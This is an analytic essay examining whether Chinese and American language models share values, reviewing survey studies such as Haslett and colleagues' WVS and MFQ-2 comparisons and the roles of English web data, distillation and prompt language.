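# Convergence of Chinese and American language models on values: the roles of English web data and distillation

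## What the hypothesis claims, and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, made by a Chinese company of the same name. A model learns to write by predicting text, and much of that text expresses opinions, so the model picks up ways of answering moral questions as well as factual ones. Researchers study these answers by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people. Most studies of American models have found that their answers are closest to those of people in Western countries. Chinese companies now build models of comparable quality, which raises the question of whether their models answer differently.

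Chinese law gives a reason to expect Chinese and American models to differ in values. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The rule does not cover models that a company or university develops but does not offer to the mainland public. Yet Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and found that all twenty answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones.

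One explanation for the convergence is that Chinese models inherit values from their training data, which includes largely English web text and text that American models wrote.

### Six premises

Set out in full, the inheritance explanation needs these claims:

1. The values of Chinese and American models are alike.
2. Chinese models learn from text that is largely English.
3. Such text carries Western values into the models that learn from it.
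4. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models.
5. Such training passes on the American model's values along with its skills.
6. Nothing else explains the likeness better.

Premises 2 and 3 describe one route, through English text, and premises 4 and 5 describe a separate one, through American models. The hypothesis holds if premises 1 and 6 are true and at least one of the routes holds.

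Any one premise can also fail while the others hold. A Chinese model's training data could be mostly English, but later training could overwrite whatever moral outlook the model learned from it. A Chinese developer could train a model on American models' answers to a million algebra and programming problems and make it better at mathematics without changing its opinions on divorce. Even if English text and distillation both transmitted values, premise 6 could still fail because developers in both countries train their models to behave as the same sort of polite, cautious assistant.

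Copying from American models would explain why Chinese models resemble American models, but not why either group resembles American people. Haslett and colleagues point out that the copied American model must have got its outlook from somewhere, and that English text is one candidate. English text could explain why both groups resemble Americans, even if no company copied another.

### How values could get into a model

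Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers trillions of words, and the model learns to predict each next piece of text from what comes before it. Suppose the training data contains thousands of sentences that begin "After the divorce, she". If most go on to describe a new flat and a new job, and few describe disgrace, the model will learn to give the flat and the job a higher probability. Premise 3 depends only on this mechanism, repeated over every subject people write about. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

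Post-training is the later stages of training that turn the model into an assistant. It uses example answers for the model to imitate, comparisons in which raters pick the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. For example, a parent might ask how hard to smack a child, and raters might compare a reply that gives instructions with one that suggests a different form of discipline. If they keep choosing the second, the model will give more replies of that kind, and it may also start to rate corporal punishment as harder to justify when given a survey.

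*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) emphasizes this later stage. It compared OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and concluded that models reflect the sociocultural values of their creators. If that is right, premise 1 is doubtful. But the published scores don't fit this conclusion neatly. On long-term orientation, a measure of how far a culture puts future rewards above present ones, GPT and Qwen both score 0.18 in English, while Llama and DeepSeek both score 1.09, so each matching pair contains one American and one Chinese model. The paper favors post-training over pretraining as the source of a model's values, arguing that developers are unlikely to have manipulated web data on a large scale. But web text could lean Western without any manipulation, simply because of who wrote it.

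Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer might send a hundred thousand questions to a strong model, save the replies, and train its own model to produce replies like them. Companies routinely do this with their own models, because a small student can perform nearly as well as a large teacher and costs much less to run. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor. US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, accuse Chinese firms of copying American technology this way, according to the Paraguayan newspaper report *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (ABC Color, 2026).

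Web contamination can leave traces similar to those of distillation without anyone intending to copy a model. For example, a student might paste a ChatGPT answer into a public forum, and a crawler might save the page, which then ends up among billions of others in a Chinese company's pretraining data. The answer is model output, as in distillation, but it arrived through web data. So American model output in a Chinese training set does not by itself establish that the developer distilled anything, and the amount of such output may differ enormously between the two cases.

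### The surveys, and what "values" means

Two questionnaires come up repeatedly. The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international survey of people's moral, social and political attitudes, and its seventh wave has 290 items. Haslett and colleagues used 19 of them, in which respondents rate an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2) has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and respondents rate on a five-point scale how well each describes them. The statements cover six concerns: care (avoiding harm to others), equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty to one's group, authority (deference and tradition) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination).

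In this debate, a model's "values" are the pattern in its answers and choices. A person who rates divorce at 8 out of 10 is more or less reporting a conviction, but nobody knows whether anything comparable lies behind a model's 8. The answers may be survey ratings, and the choices may come from dilemmas. For *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 14,400 situations with two possible courses of action each and translated them into five further languages. This definition is enough for the hypothesis, since a user who asks for advice on a marriage gets the answer whether or not the model believes it.

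It does need the pattern to hold reasonably still, and often it doesn't. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value questions to twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. They ran each question with ten random seeds (the seed settles the chance element in a model's output) and, separately, with 30 wordings of the instructions. For each model and question they then computed

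noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more with chance and phrasing than answers vary between models. This happened in 49 of 117 usable cases (42 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, departed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. Two models could not be placed because they refused some questions; Llama 3.1 declined to rate homosexuality or abortion under any wording.

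This matters for premise 1, because failing to find a difference between two models is poor evidence that they are alike if the instrument is too noisy to separate them. Noise is a much worse explanation for a consistent lean in one direction, and Nguyen and Ahmad also found such a lean.

### Four things called convergence

That lean is one of several findings called "convergence", and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

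Mutual similarity means that Chinese and American models give answers close to one another's. Testing it requires comparing models with each other. Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, so their result does not settle whether the models are similar to each other. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) directly compared 18 models from 11 vendors in three countries. The median agreement between two models was 0.093, against 0.040 between two human readers. The size of that gap depends on the scoring procedure, and the task was to judge texts, so the study is at best indirect evidence about morals.

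Common skew means that both groups of models are closer to one human population than to another, in this case closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The models need not be close to each other. Nguyen and Ahmad placed their models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries along one axis from concern with survival to concern with self-expression and another from traditional to secular. All ten models that gave enough answers, including four Chinese ones, landed in the self-expressive half, but they were spread out within it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are about three map units apart, while GPT-4o and the Chinese model Yi-6B are about half a unit apart. The exact positions are not very reliable, since changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, but the shared lean toward self-expression remained. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't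 show whether the Chinese models would have landed in the same place in Chinese.

Convergence means that models grow more alike over time, and models can be alike without doing so. The evidence for it is mixed even outside the moral domain. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other*, agreement is 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick one answer to questions with many acceptable answers, and "oak" made up 95 percent of the answers to one question. After controlling for model tier, however, it found no trend by release order across the whole panel. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist over successive releases, while the latest generation of Claude became less so. *Utility Engineering* (2025) is closer to the subject of values because it measured which outcomes models prefer. It found that preferences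 grow more alike as models get larger, and it suggests that overlapping pretraining data may be the reason. Larger models tend to be newer, but a trend with size does not imply a trend with release date.

The last possibility is that models share a profile that matches no human population. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted WVS respondents into five types according to ten basic values, such as power, stimulation and self-direction. It then compared models with these types and concluded that their values differ from human ones. Similarly, models' answers to the trivial questions in *The One-Word Census* were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. A model can be "closer to Americans" than to another population and still be far from both.

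### A hard case

A hypothetical Chinese model might answer like an American on divorce and like its government on Taiwan, and Chinese rules push models towards this pattern. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lists content that violates the core socialist values. The list includes incitement of separatism and undermining national unity, which in official usage cover support for Taiwanese independence. It does not mention divorce. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of the standard's 31 risks, and the reference test method calls for at least 50 questions on each risk in the core-values list. A developer who trains a model to pass will control its answers on Taiwan but may well leave its answers on divorce as earlier training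 shaped them.

Whether this model is similar to American models depends on the mix of questions. It would look close to them on a survey with nineteen questions about private conduct, but far from them if those nineteen were about sovereignty. It shares the common skew on divorce, and presumably lies nearer to Chinese respondents on Taiwan. Its answers to those two questions, taken together, may not match the average for either country's people. Determining whether it is becoming more like American models requires comparing it with its predecessors, and successive releases could move closer to American models on one subject while moving away on the other.

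Existing surveys cover moral questions such as divorce better than political ones. Haslett and colleagues used only the ethical items of the World Values Survey, partly because it lacks Chinese responses on some other subjects, including security and political regimes. Their result therefore concerns private and social morality, and premise 1 has to be judged separately for each subject.

The twelve official values, taken as general principles, do not separate the two countries' models much either. Xu and colleagues, who call the list "Chinese Social Values", tested models on dilemmas in which one option upholds a value from the list and the other puts short-term or personal gain first. Asked in Chinese how strongly they agreed with the first option, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 89.0 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.5. The French model Mistral-7B scored 63.6 in Chinese but 88.1 in English,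 so its low score has more to do with the language than with the values. The Qwen models did, however, support freedom less strongly than Llama. Most assistants would prefer integrity to personal gain whoever built them, and a Chinese model can satisfy the official list at this general level while rating divorce as an American would.

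## Surveys on which Chinese and American models answer alike

The fullest test of whether Chinese and American models lean the same way on private and social morality is a 2025 survey by Haslett and colleagues, which compared twenty models with large samples of people from both countries. The little earlier evidence pointed towards a difference. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared two American models with two Chinese ones and found the American pair individualist and the Chinese pair collectivist. But their only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom they used as a stand-in for Westerners on the theory that young, educated people have more individualist values.

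### Twenty models and two questionnaires

The ten American models are three Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT models from OpenAI, two Gemini models from Google and two Llama models from Meta. The ten Chinese models are two each from DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen line) and Moonshot (the Kimi line), and one each from the Ernie, GLM, Baichuan and Yi lines. The newest of them date from mid-2025, and most of these companies have since replaced the models in the study.

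Each model answered the MFQ-2 and the 19 WVS items about which actions are justifiable, in English and in Chinese. In each language, the instructions told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or did not mention nationality, making six conditions. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the researchers gave each model each questionnaire 20 times per condition and averaged the ratings for each item. The human answers came from existing datasets, with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the MFQ-2, and 2,808 and 2,357 for the WVS.

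Each respondent, human or model, is then a list of 36 ratings or of 19. Some people give high ratings to everything, which would make them look different from people who share their priorities but use the scale more sparingly. So the researchers standardised each list first: they subtracted the respondent's own average rating and divided by the respondent's own standard deviation, which is the typical distance of the ratings from that average. Then they measured how far two standardised lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

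cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Because standardised answers average zero, it equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings.

Cosine similarity between standardised ratings captures respondents' relative priorities, which these surveys are designed to find, but not their overall level of approval. Suppose one respondent rates divorce 9, corporal punishment 5 and terrorism 1 on the ten-point scale of justifiability, and another rates them 6, 4 and 2. Both lists standardise to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so their cosine similarity is 1, even though the first respondent approves of divorce almost without reservation and the second approves only mildly. When a model "answers like an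 American" in this study, its ratings of the 19 actions have roughly the same relative spacing as Americans' ratings, but they could be a good deal higher or lower.

### The size of the lean

Haslett and colleagues computed each model's similarity to every individual person, then ran a regression to see how it depended on the person's nationality and the model's country of origin. On the WVS, the models were less similar to Chinese people than to Americans by .30. This gap barely depended on the model's country of origin. The interaction between nationality and origin was .03, which, given how the researchers coded the variables, means a gap of about .285 for Chinese models and .315 for American ones. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about .175 and the interaction was far from significant (p > .7), so the study gives no evidence that Chinese models answer that questionnaire less like Americans than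 American models do.

To find out which questions produce the gap, the researchers removed one question at a time (or, for the MFQ-2, one moral concern at a time) and recomputed the similarities. On the MFQ-2, the gap shrank only when they removed the six care items, which reduced it by .056, nearly a third of the total. Americans and models gave care their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents gave it average ones. Training methods may explain why models rate care so high. Removing loyalty or authority widened the gap and brought the models closer to people of both nationalities, so the models differ from Americans as well as Chinese respondents on these two concerns.

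On the WVS, four items stood out:

| Item | How Chinese respondents differ from Americans | Fall in the gap without the item |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | less justifiable | .028 |
| Corporal punishment | more justifiable | .025 |
| Casual sex | less justifiable | .019 |
| Claiming government benefits one is not entitled to | more justifiable | .018 |

Abortion (.008) and divorce (.007) had smaller effects in the same direction. The four effects add up to .09, against a total gap of .278 in this version of the regression. Effects of removing single items don't add up exactly, but most of the gap seems to come from many small differences across the other fifteen items. Haslett and colleagues' claim that the American lean comes from "a few questions" is therefore a bit strong.

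The models differed by country of origin on only one item. Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what one might expect from Chinese regulation. They were therefore further from Chinese respondents on that item.

### Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it is Chinese

Changing the language or the persona moved the models in the expected direction, by a modest amount. For each factor, Haslett and colleagues compared cases where it matched the human respondents (for example, a Chinese-language survey and Chinese people) with cases where it did not. A match raised similarity by the following amounts:

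| Matching factor | MFQ-2 | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Survey language | .017 | .042 |
| Persona | .014 | .038 |
| Country where the model was built | .004 | .008 |

When a model switches from English to Chinese, its similarity to Chinese people rises and its similarity to Americans falls, so the gap between the two closes by roughly twice the figure in the table. For language on the WVS, that is about .08, or a bit over a quarter of the gap. Changing the persona from American to Chinese closes it by about another .08. The country where the model was built makes a difference of under .02. Changing a model's instructions can therefore shift its answers by several times the typical difference between a Chinese model and an American one.

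By the same rough arithmetic, a Chinese model still has a gap of about .2 on the WVS even when it answers in Chinese and is told to be Chinese. On the same survey, telling models that they were Chinese moved the American ones slightly more than the Chinese ones.

### Leaning the same way without being alike

The study compares models only with people, so it establishes that the models share a skew but not that they answer alike. Models with the same skew can still give quite different answers.

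Take a survey with three items. Standardised answers to three items must sum to zero, so once two are known the third is fixed, and all possible answers lie in a plane. Since standardising also gives every list the same length, a respondent's position in the plane is just a direction, which can be written as an angle. Put the average American at 0 degrees and the average Chinese respondent at 180. Put one model at +50 degrees and another at −50. The standardised answers are:

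| | Angle | Divorce | Corporal punishment | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0° | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Chinese people | 180° | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Model A | +50° | 0.91 | 0.48 | −1.39 |
| Model B | −50° | 0.91 | −1.39 | 0.48 |

The similarity of two respondents is the cosine of the angle between them. Each model is 50 degrees from the Americans (cosine .64) and 130 degrees from the Chinese (cosine −.64), so both lean strongly American. But the models are 100 degrees from each other (cosine −.17). Both agree with Americans that divorce is the most justifiable of the three. They disagree about the other two, since model A finds the death penalty the least justifiable and model B finds corporal punishment so.

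If two models each have a cosine of c with the same population, their cosine with each other can be as low as 2c² − 1, which is positive only when c is above about .71. Two models that each have a cosine of .9 with Americans must have at least .62 with each other, but at .64 they may have nothing in common beyond their lean toward Americans. The more items a survey has, the more ways two models can be equally far from Americans in different directions. So the twenty models could in principle all lean American and still be quite unlike each other.

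### How much weight the study can bear

The study compared the models with only two human populations, Americans and Chinese people. A model that ranks homosexuality and casual sex as more acceptable than corporal punishment will be closer to Americans than to Chinese people, but it might be closer still to Swedes. "American values" here means only that a model's answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people.

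Refusals also reduce the evidence. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 did not rate some WVS items, such as abortion, in any of the 20 attempts, so the researchers left them out of the main WVS analysis. That leaves eight Chinese models and seven American ones. More models answered when they were assigned a nationality to play, and the analysis with personas leaves out only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. But DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 are missing from both analyses, so on the WVS the claim about "all" the models covers at most eighteen. The refusals are not random either. Abortion is one of the items on which the two populations disagree, and a model that refuses to rate it may well differ in its training from one that answers.

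The estimated effects of country of origin are much less precise than they look. The standard errors in the analysis of language, persona and origin are around .001, so even the .008 effect of origin on the WVS looks highly significant. The article describes a plain linear regression over pairs of a person and a model. With 5,165 people, 17 models, two languages and two personas, there are about 350,000 pairs. If the similarities have a standard deviation of around .3, a standard error of .001 is about what one gets by treating every pair as an independent observation. But the pairs are not independent, and comparing Kimi K2 with another thousand people adds no information about Chinese models in general.

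The precision of a comparison between Chinese and American models depends mainly on the number of models. If the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of .05 for reasons unrelated to country, such as size or release date, the difference between a group of eight and a group of seven would have a standard error of about .026. The reported interaction of .03 would then be barely distinguishable from zero. The .05 is an assumption, but the true uncertainty is surely many times larger than .001. The real effect of origin could also be somewhat larger than the reported one.

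The overall lean doesn't depend on those standard errors, since it appears in model after model, but it does need a baseline. When Haslett and colleagues compared the Chinese respondents' average ratings on the MFQ-2 with those of individuals, the average was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. One possible reason is that Americans answer this questionnaire more uniformly, in which case almost any sensible set of answers will look somewhat American. The researchers found that each of the twenty models had a substantially larger American lean than the average Chinese answer did. So the models' lean on the MFQ-2 is real, but part of the gap of .175 may come from the questionnaire. On the WVS, the average Chinese answer is closer to Chinese people, which makes the WVS result the better evidence, despite the missing models.

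### The same lean on another questionnaire

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar lean with a third survey. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They used the 24-question survey that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede designed to score countries on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance, which is the acceptance of hierarchy. They gave it to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models, twenty times in each condition. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences between the two on the six dimensions, and counted a total of 90 or less as a strong match.

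When asked in English and given no nationality, four models matched the United States strongly. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were closest, at distances of 68.5 and 76.25, followed by the American models GPT-5 (76.75) and GPT-4o (86.5). GPT-4, also American, was the closest to China relative to the United States, but it matched neither country well, at 127.75 from China and 191.75 from the United States.

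These numbers may not reflect the models' own values, because Luther and Brown changed the wording of the questions from "do you feel" to "does the average person feel" to make sure that the models answered. In English, with no country mentioned, a model could reasonably assume that the average person is American. That assumption can't fully explain the results, because both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States in all six conditions, including those in Chinese and those with instructions to answer as someone from China.

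The scoring is a more serious problem. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, and Luther and Brown set the constants so that the models' scores would fall between 0 and 100. A different constant would shift every model's score on that dimension by the same amount, moving the models closer to a country or further from it. The distances to the United States and China therefore depend partly on the choice of constants, not only on the models' answers. Differences between models are unaffected, because the constant cancels out. So the study is better evidence that DeepSeek's models are as American as OpenAI's than that either company's models are American in absolute terms.

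*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* reached the opposite conclusion on the same six dimensions when it questioned each country's models in that country's language. But it took the median of only two models per country, and the individual models' scores do not clearly separate by country.

### Newer models on a map of the world

All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 American, Chinese and European models, some more recent and some older, and placed them on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots survival against self-expression values and traditional against secular values. The article is titled "AI models' values are very different from most people's".

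It helps to know how such a map comes about. Nguyen and Ahmad rebuilt it from ten survey questions. They took each country's average answer to each question, standardised the averages, and used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce the ten numbers to two. They then stretched and shifted those two numbers to fit the published map:

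x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

The same steps turn a model's answers into a point among the countries. Two models that are far apart on the map must have answered differently, but because the map reduces ten numbers to two, models that are close together may still differ in ways the axes don't capture.

According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all the models, including the Chinese ones, landed in the self-expression half of the map, except Talkie, which was trained only on texts published before 1931. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further toward self-expression than Sweden, the furthest country in that direction. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that the questions were in English and that the models were often more extreme than the average respondent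 in every country surveyed. GPT models, for example, were more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

This confirms the common skew for a newer generation, but the label "American" does not fit it well. On the map, Americans are fairly religious and China is among the more secular countries. A model that is more secular than Japan is therefore closer to Chinese people than to Americans on that axis, though it is closer to Americans on the self-expression axis. Haslett and colleagues' 19 items cover sex, violence, honesty and the end of life rather than belief in God or the importance of religion, so they mostly measure the contrast on which the models look American. Luther and Brown cite Tao and colleagues (2024) among several earlier studies that found American models biased towards WEIRD societies in general, and "WEIRD" describes the models on *The Economist*'s map better than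 "American" does.

Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, notes that the models are surprisingly far apart, and that the distances do not follow company or country. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 are "near-twins", and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash are also close to each other, but R1 and DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the secular axis. Il Post reports that Chinese models mostly give progressive answers on abortion, same-sex marriage and American gun control, with the one exception of DeepSeek's V3.2, which it describes as particularly conservative. Newstream reports that a DeepSeek model is the most secular of all the models.

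Whether DeepSeek resembles GPT therefore depends on which DeepSeek model one picks, and a study with one or two models per company could find either a strong likeness or a strong difference between the countries. Closeness on the map is weaker evidence of likeness than distance is of difference, because the map leaves out some information and because a change in the tone of the instructions can move a model on it. Only an unusually unstable model would cross the whole secular axis because of such a change, so at least the distance between R1 and V4 Flash probably reflects a real difference.

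Tunguz attributes the closest match between models to shared training data and similar labellers (the people who rate answers during training), and the gap between the distant pair to different choices in post-training. This is plausible, but the map can't confirm it because it shows only where the models ended up. It does show that developers in any country can still make a large difference despite the American lean. The likeness also did not extend to politics, where DeepSeek and Qwen would not call Taiwan an independent state, although neither would xAI's Grok, an American model.

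### Comparing the models with each other

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, directly tested how similar five American and five Chinese models were to one another. They used two measures based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, achievement and power. The first was a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits of people, in which respondents rate how much each person is like them. The second used 3,000 requests for advice about work, money, study, relationships and ethics that people had posted on Reddit, an American discussion site. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible actions that expressed the different values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. A model's profile was the share of its choices that went to each value.

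On the questionnaire, every pair of models correlated above .85, except pairs that included Gemini, an American model, whose average correlation with the others was .70. All the models ranked self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. On the advice questions, every pair correlated between .99 and 1.00, and the Chinese and American models were almost indistinguishable.

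The correlation of .99 is partly a product of the method, so it is weaker evidence of mutual similarity than it looks. Each profile reduces thousands of choices to ten numbers, and two models can get the same totals while choosing differently on many individual questions. Some options are also better advice than others. If someone asks what to do about a flatmate who is behind with the rent, agreeing on a payment plan (benevolence) is likely to be good advice, and threatening to have the flatmate thrown out (power) is likely to be poor advice. Any sensible adviser will pick the first more often, whatever their culture.

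The human results support this reading. Individual people varied a great deal, with correlations between pairs ranging from −.79 to .98, and Huang and colleagues contrast this with the uniformity of the models. But each person answered only about 110 of the questions, so chance accounts for some of that spread. The average answers of the 47 people who passed the attention checks correlated .99 with the models' answers, so the models are no more like each other than they are like the average of a few dozen people. All 47 were born and living in the United States. The average of a Chinese sample might also have correlated .99 with the models, in which case the advice questions could not distinguish Chinese from American respondents as groups.

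The questionnaire is the better guide of the two because it allowed Gemini's answers to differ. But like Haslett and colleagues' surveys, it measures what a model says about its values, which is a weak guide to what the model recommends. The correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its advice profile averaged only .32, compared with .41 for people.

Rating scales make it easy for models to look alike, because a model can give top marks to care, fairness and loyalty all at once. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) limited the top marks by having twelve models, three each from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, rank 140 moral statements. The top eight statements scored +4, the next twelve +3, and so on down to −4 for the bottom eight. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the same statements in the same way, and the researchers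 used their answers as the standard of comparison.

The study found that the model families differed markedly in how closely their priorities matched the human ones, and that a model could match well overall but poorly in a particular region of values. So two models could give the same ratings on the MFQ-2 and still make opposite choices when loyalty conflicts with fairness. But these results are not evidence of a difference between countries. The study covered two families from each country, so a difference between families need not be one between Chinese and American models, and the wording of the instructions also changed the results noticeably.

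*The Economist*'s map suggests that other things about a model matter more than its country, and there are signs of the same pattern in models that carry out tasks. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested the values that models show when they work as agents, and found one broad profile that the models share, with particular models departing from it in places. It ranks fourteen values by the priority each model gives them. Comparing five of these rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, gives:

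| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 | .96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .94 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | .93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | .84 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini | .77 |

DeepSeek V3.2, the Chinese model, is closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's larger models than either is to its own company's smaller model, and the two small American models resemble each other. Five models are too few to say that size is the reason. But Il Post describes DeepSeek V3.2 as particularly conservative on *The Economist*'s survey, so the same model can look like an outlier on one survey and sit in the middle of the American models on another.

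## Where the two groups differ: prompt language, instrument and subject

Several studies report that Chinese and American models answer differently, which would count against premise 1. How much depends on the cause of the difference. The origin effect is the difference associated with the country where a company built the model, other things being equal. The prompt-language effect is the difference between one model's answers when users question it in two languages. People in China mostly question Chinese models in Chinese, and Americans mostly question American models in English, so comparing the answers the two publics see mixes the two effects. Separating them requires questioning every model in both languages.

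### Answers group by language more than by country

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, still a preliminary draft, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They used the survey's own wording in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). They asked each question 300 times to get a distribution of answers, such as 70 percent "agree" and 30 percent "disagree".

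To compare two distributions P and Q, they first averaged them into a mixture M, and then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

M = ½(P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly M predicts answers that come from P or Q. The JSD is zero when the two distributions are the same and largest when they have no answer in common. If a model agrees with a statement in 50 percent of attempts in English and in 80 percent in Chinese, the JSD is about 0.07 with base-2 logarithms or 0.05 with natural ones.

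For most questions, the divergence between languages was close to zero in all four models. A minority had much larger divergences, mostly between English and Chinese and seldom between the two Chinese scripts. Han and Liu then plotted each model in each language as a point, with similar sets of answers close together. The points grouped by language. A Chinese and an American model answering in English tended to be closer to each other than either was to itself in Chinese.

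This result supports one part of premise 1. Han and Liu found the models' ideological positions relatively close together within each language. If country of origin mattered most, GPT and Llama would form one group and DeepSeek and Qwen another, whatever the language, but they report no such grouping.

Grouping by language is also compatible with a common skew towards Americans. Take a scale on which the average American is at 0 and the average Chinese respondent is at 10, and suppose two models have these positions:

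| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Chinese model | 2.0 | 4.0 |

All four positions are below 5, so both models are closer to Americans in both languages. The models are half a point apart when prompted in the same language, but changing the language moves each by two points. Someone who compared the American model in English with the Chinese model in Chinese would find a gap of 2.5 points and might attribute it to the models' countries, although four-fifths of it comes from the language.

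Han and Liu's study probably understates the origin effect. The survey's mainland Chinese version left out some politically sensitive questions, so the models did not get them in simplified Chinese. Judging by the number of answers, about 30 questions are missing, probably including some of those on which Chinese and American models would differ most. The 260 questions also include some factual ones, such as what Amnesty International works on, which produced the least disagreement. The models disagreed most on whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy.

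The four models also reacted alike to persuasion. Han and Liu showed them short texts arguing for a conservative or a liberal view, for example on immigration, and measured how far their answers moved. Conservative texts had the most effect in English, and liberal texts had the most effect in simplified Chinese. One possible reason is that models already give fairly liberal answers in English, which leaves a liberal text little room to move them further.

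### Asking in Chinese does not reliably make a model answer like Chinese people

The prompt-language effect could mean that models take on the outlook of the people who speak the language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and thirteen countries. For each question, they took the model's plain English answer as its baseline (B) and compared it with its answer under a new condition (R) and with the distribution of answers from the matching human respondents (H). With d as a distance from 0 to 1, they computed

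shift = d(R, B)

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Shift measures how far the answer moved, and alignment measures whether it moved towards the human answers. In one condition, the researchers only translated the question. In another, they asked the model to predict how someone from the country would answer. The results, averaged over all the countries, were:

| Model | Shift, translation only | Alignment, translation only | Shift, prediction | Alignment, prediction |
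|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .137 | −.005 | .261 | .073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .105 | −.010 | .209 | .019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .128 | .012 | .238 | .075 |
| Qwen3-235B | .128 | −.034 | .255 | .034 |

Translating the questions changed the models' answers but, on average, brought them no closer to those of people who speak the language. Qwen, the only Chinese model, shifted about as much as the American models, but its answers moved further away from the human ones than theirs did. When the models were asked to predict how people in a given country would answer, all four moved closer to the human answers, and China was among the countries where the improvement was consistently large. So models can approximate Chinese opinion better than they do when simply asked a question in Chinese.

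Haslett and colleagues found that asking in Chinese made models somewhat more similar to Chinese people. This is compatible with Wedgwood and colleagues' result, because Haslett and colleagues asked only moral questions, while Wedgwood and colleagues averaged over seven languages and a much wider range of subjects. Religion and gender roles were among the easier subjects for the models to adapt on, and trust in institutions was among the hardest.

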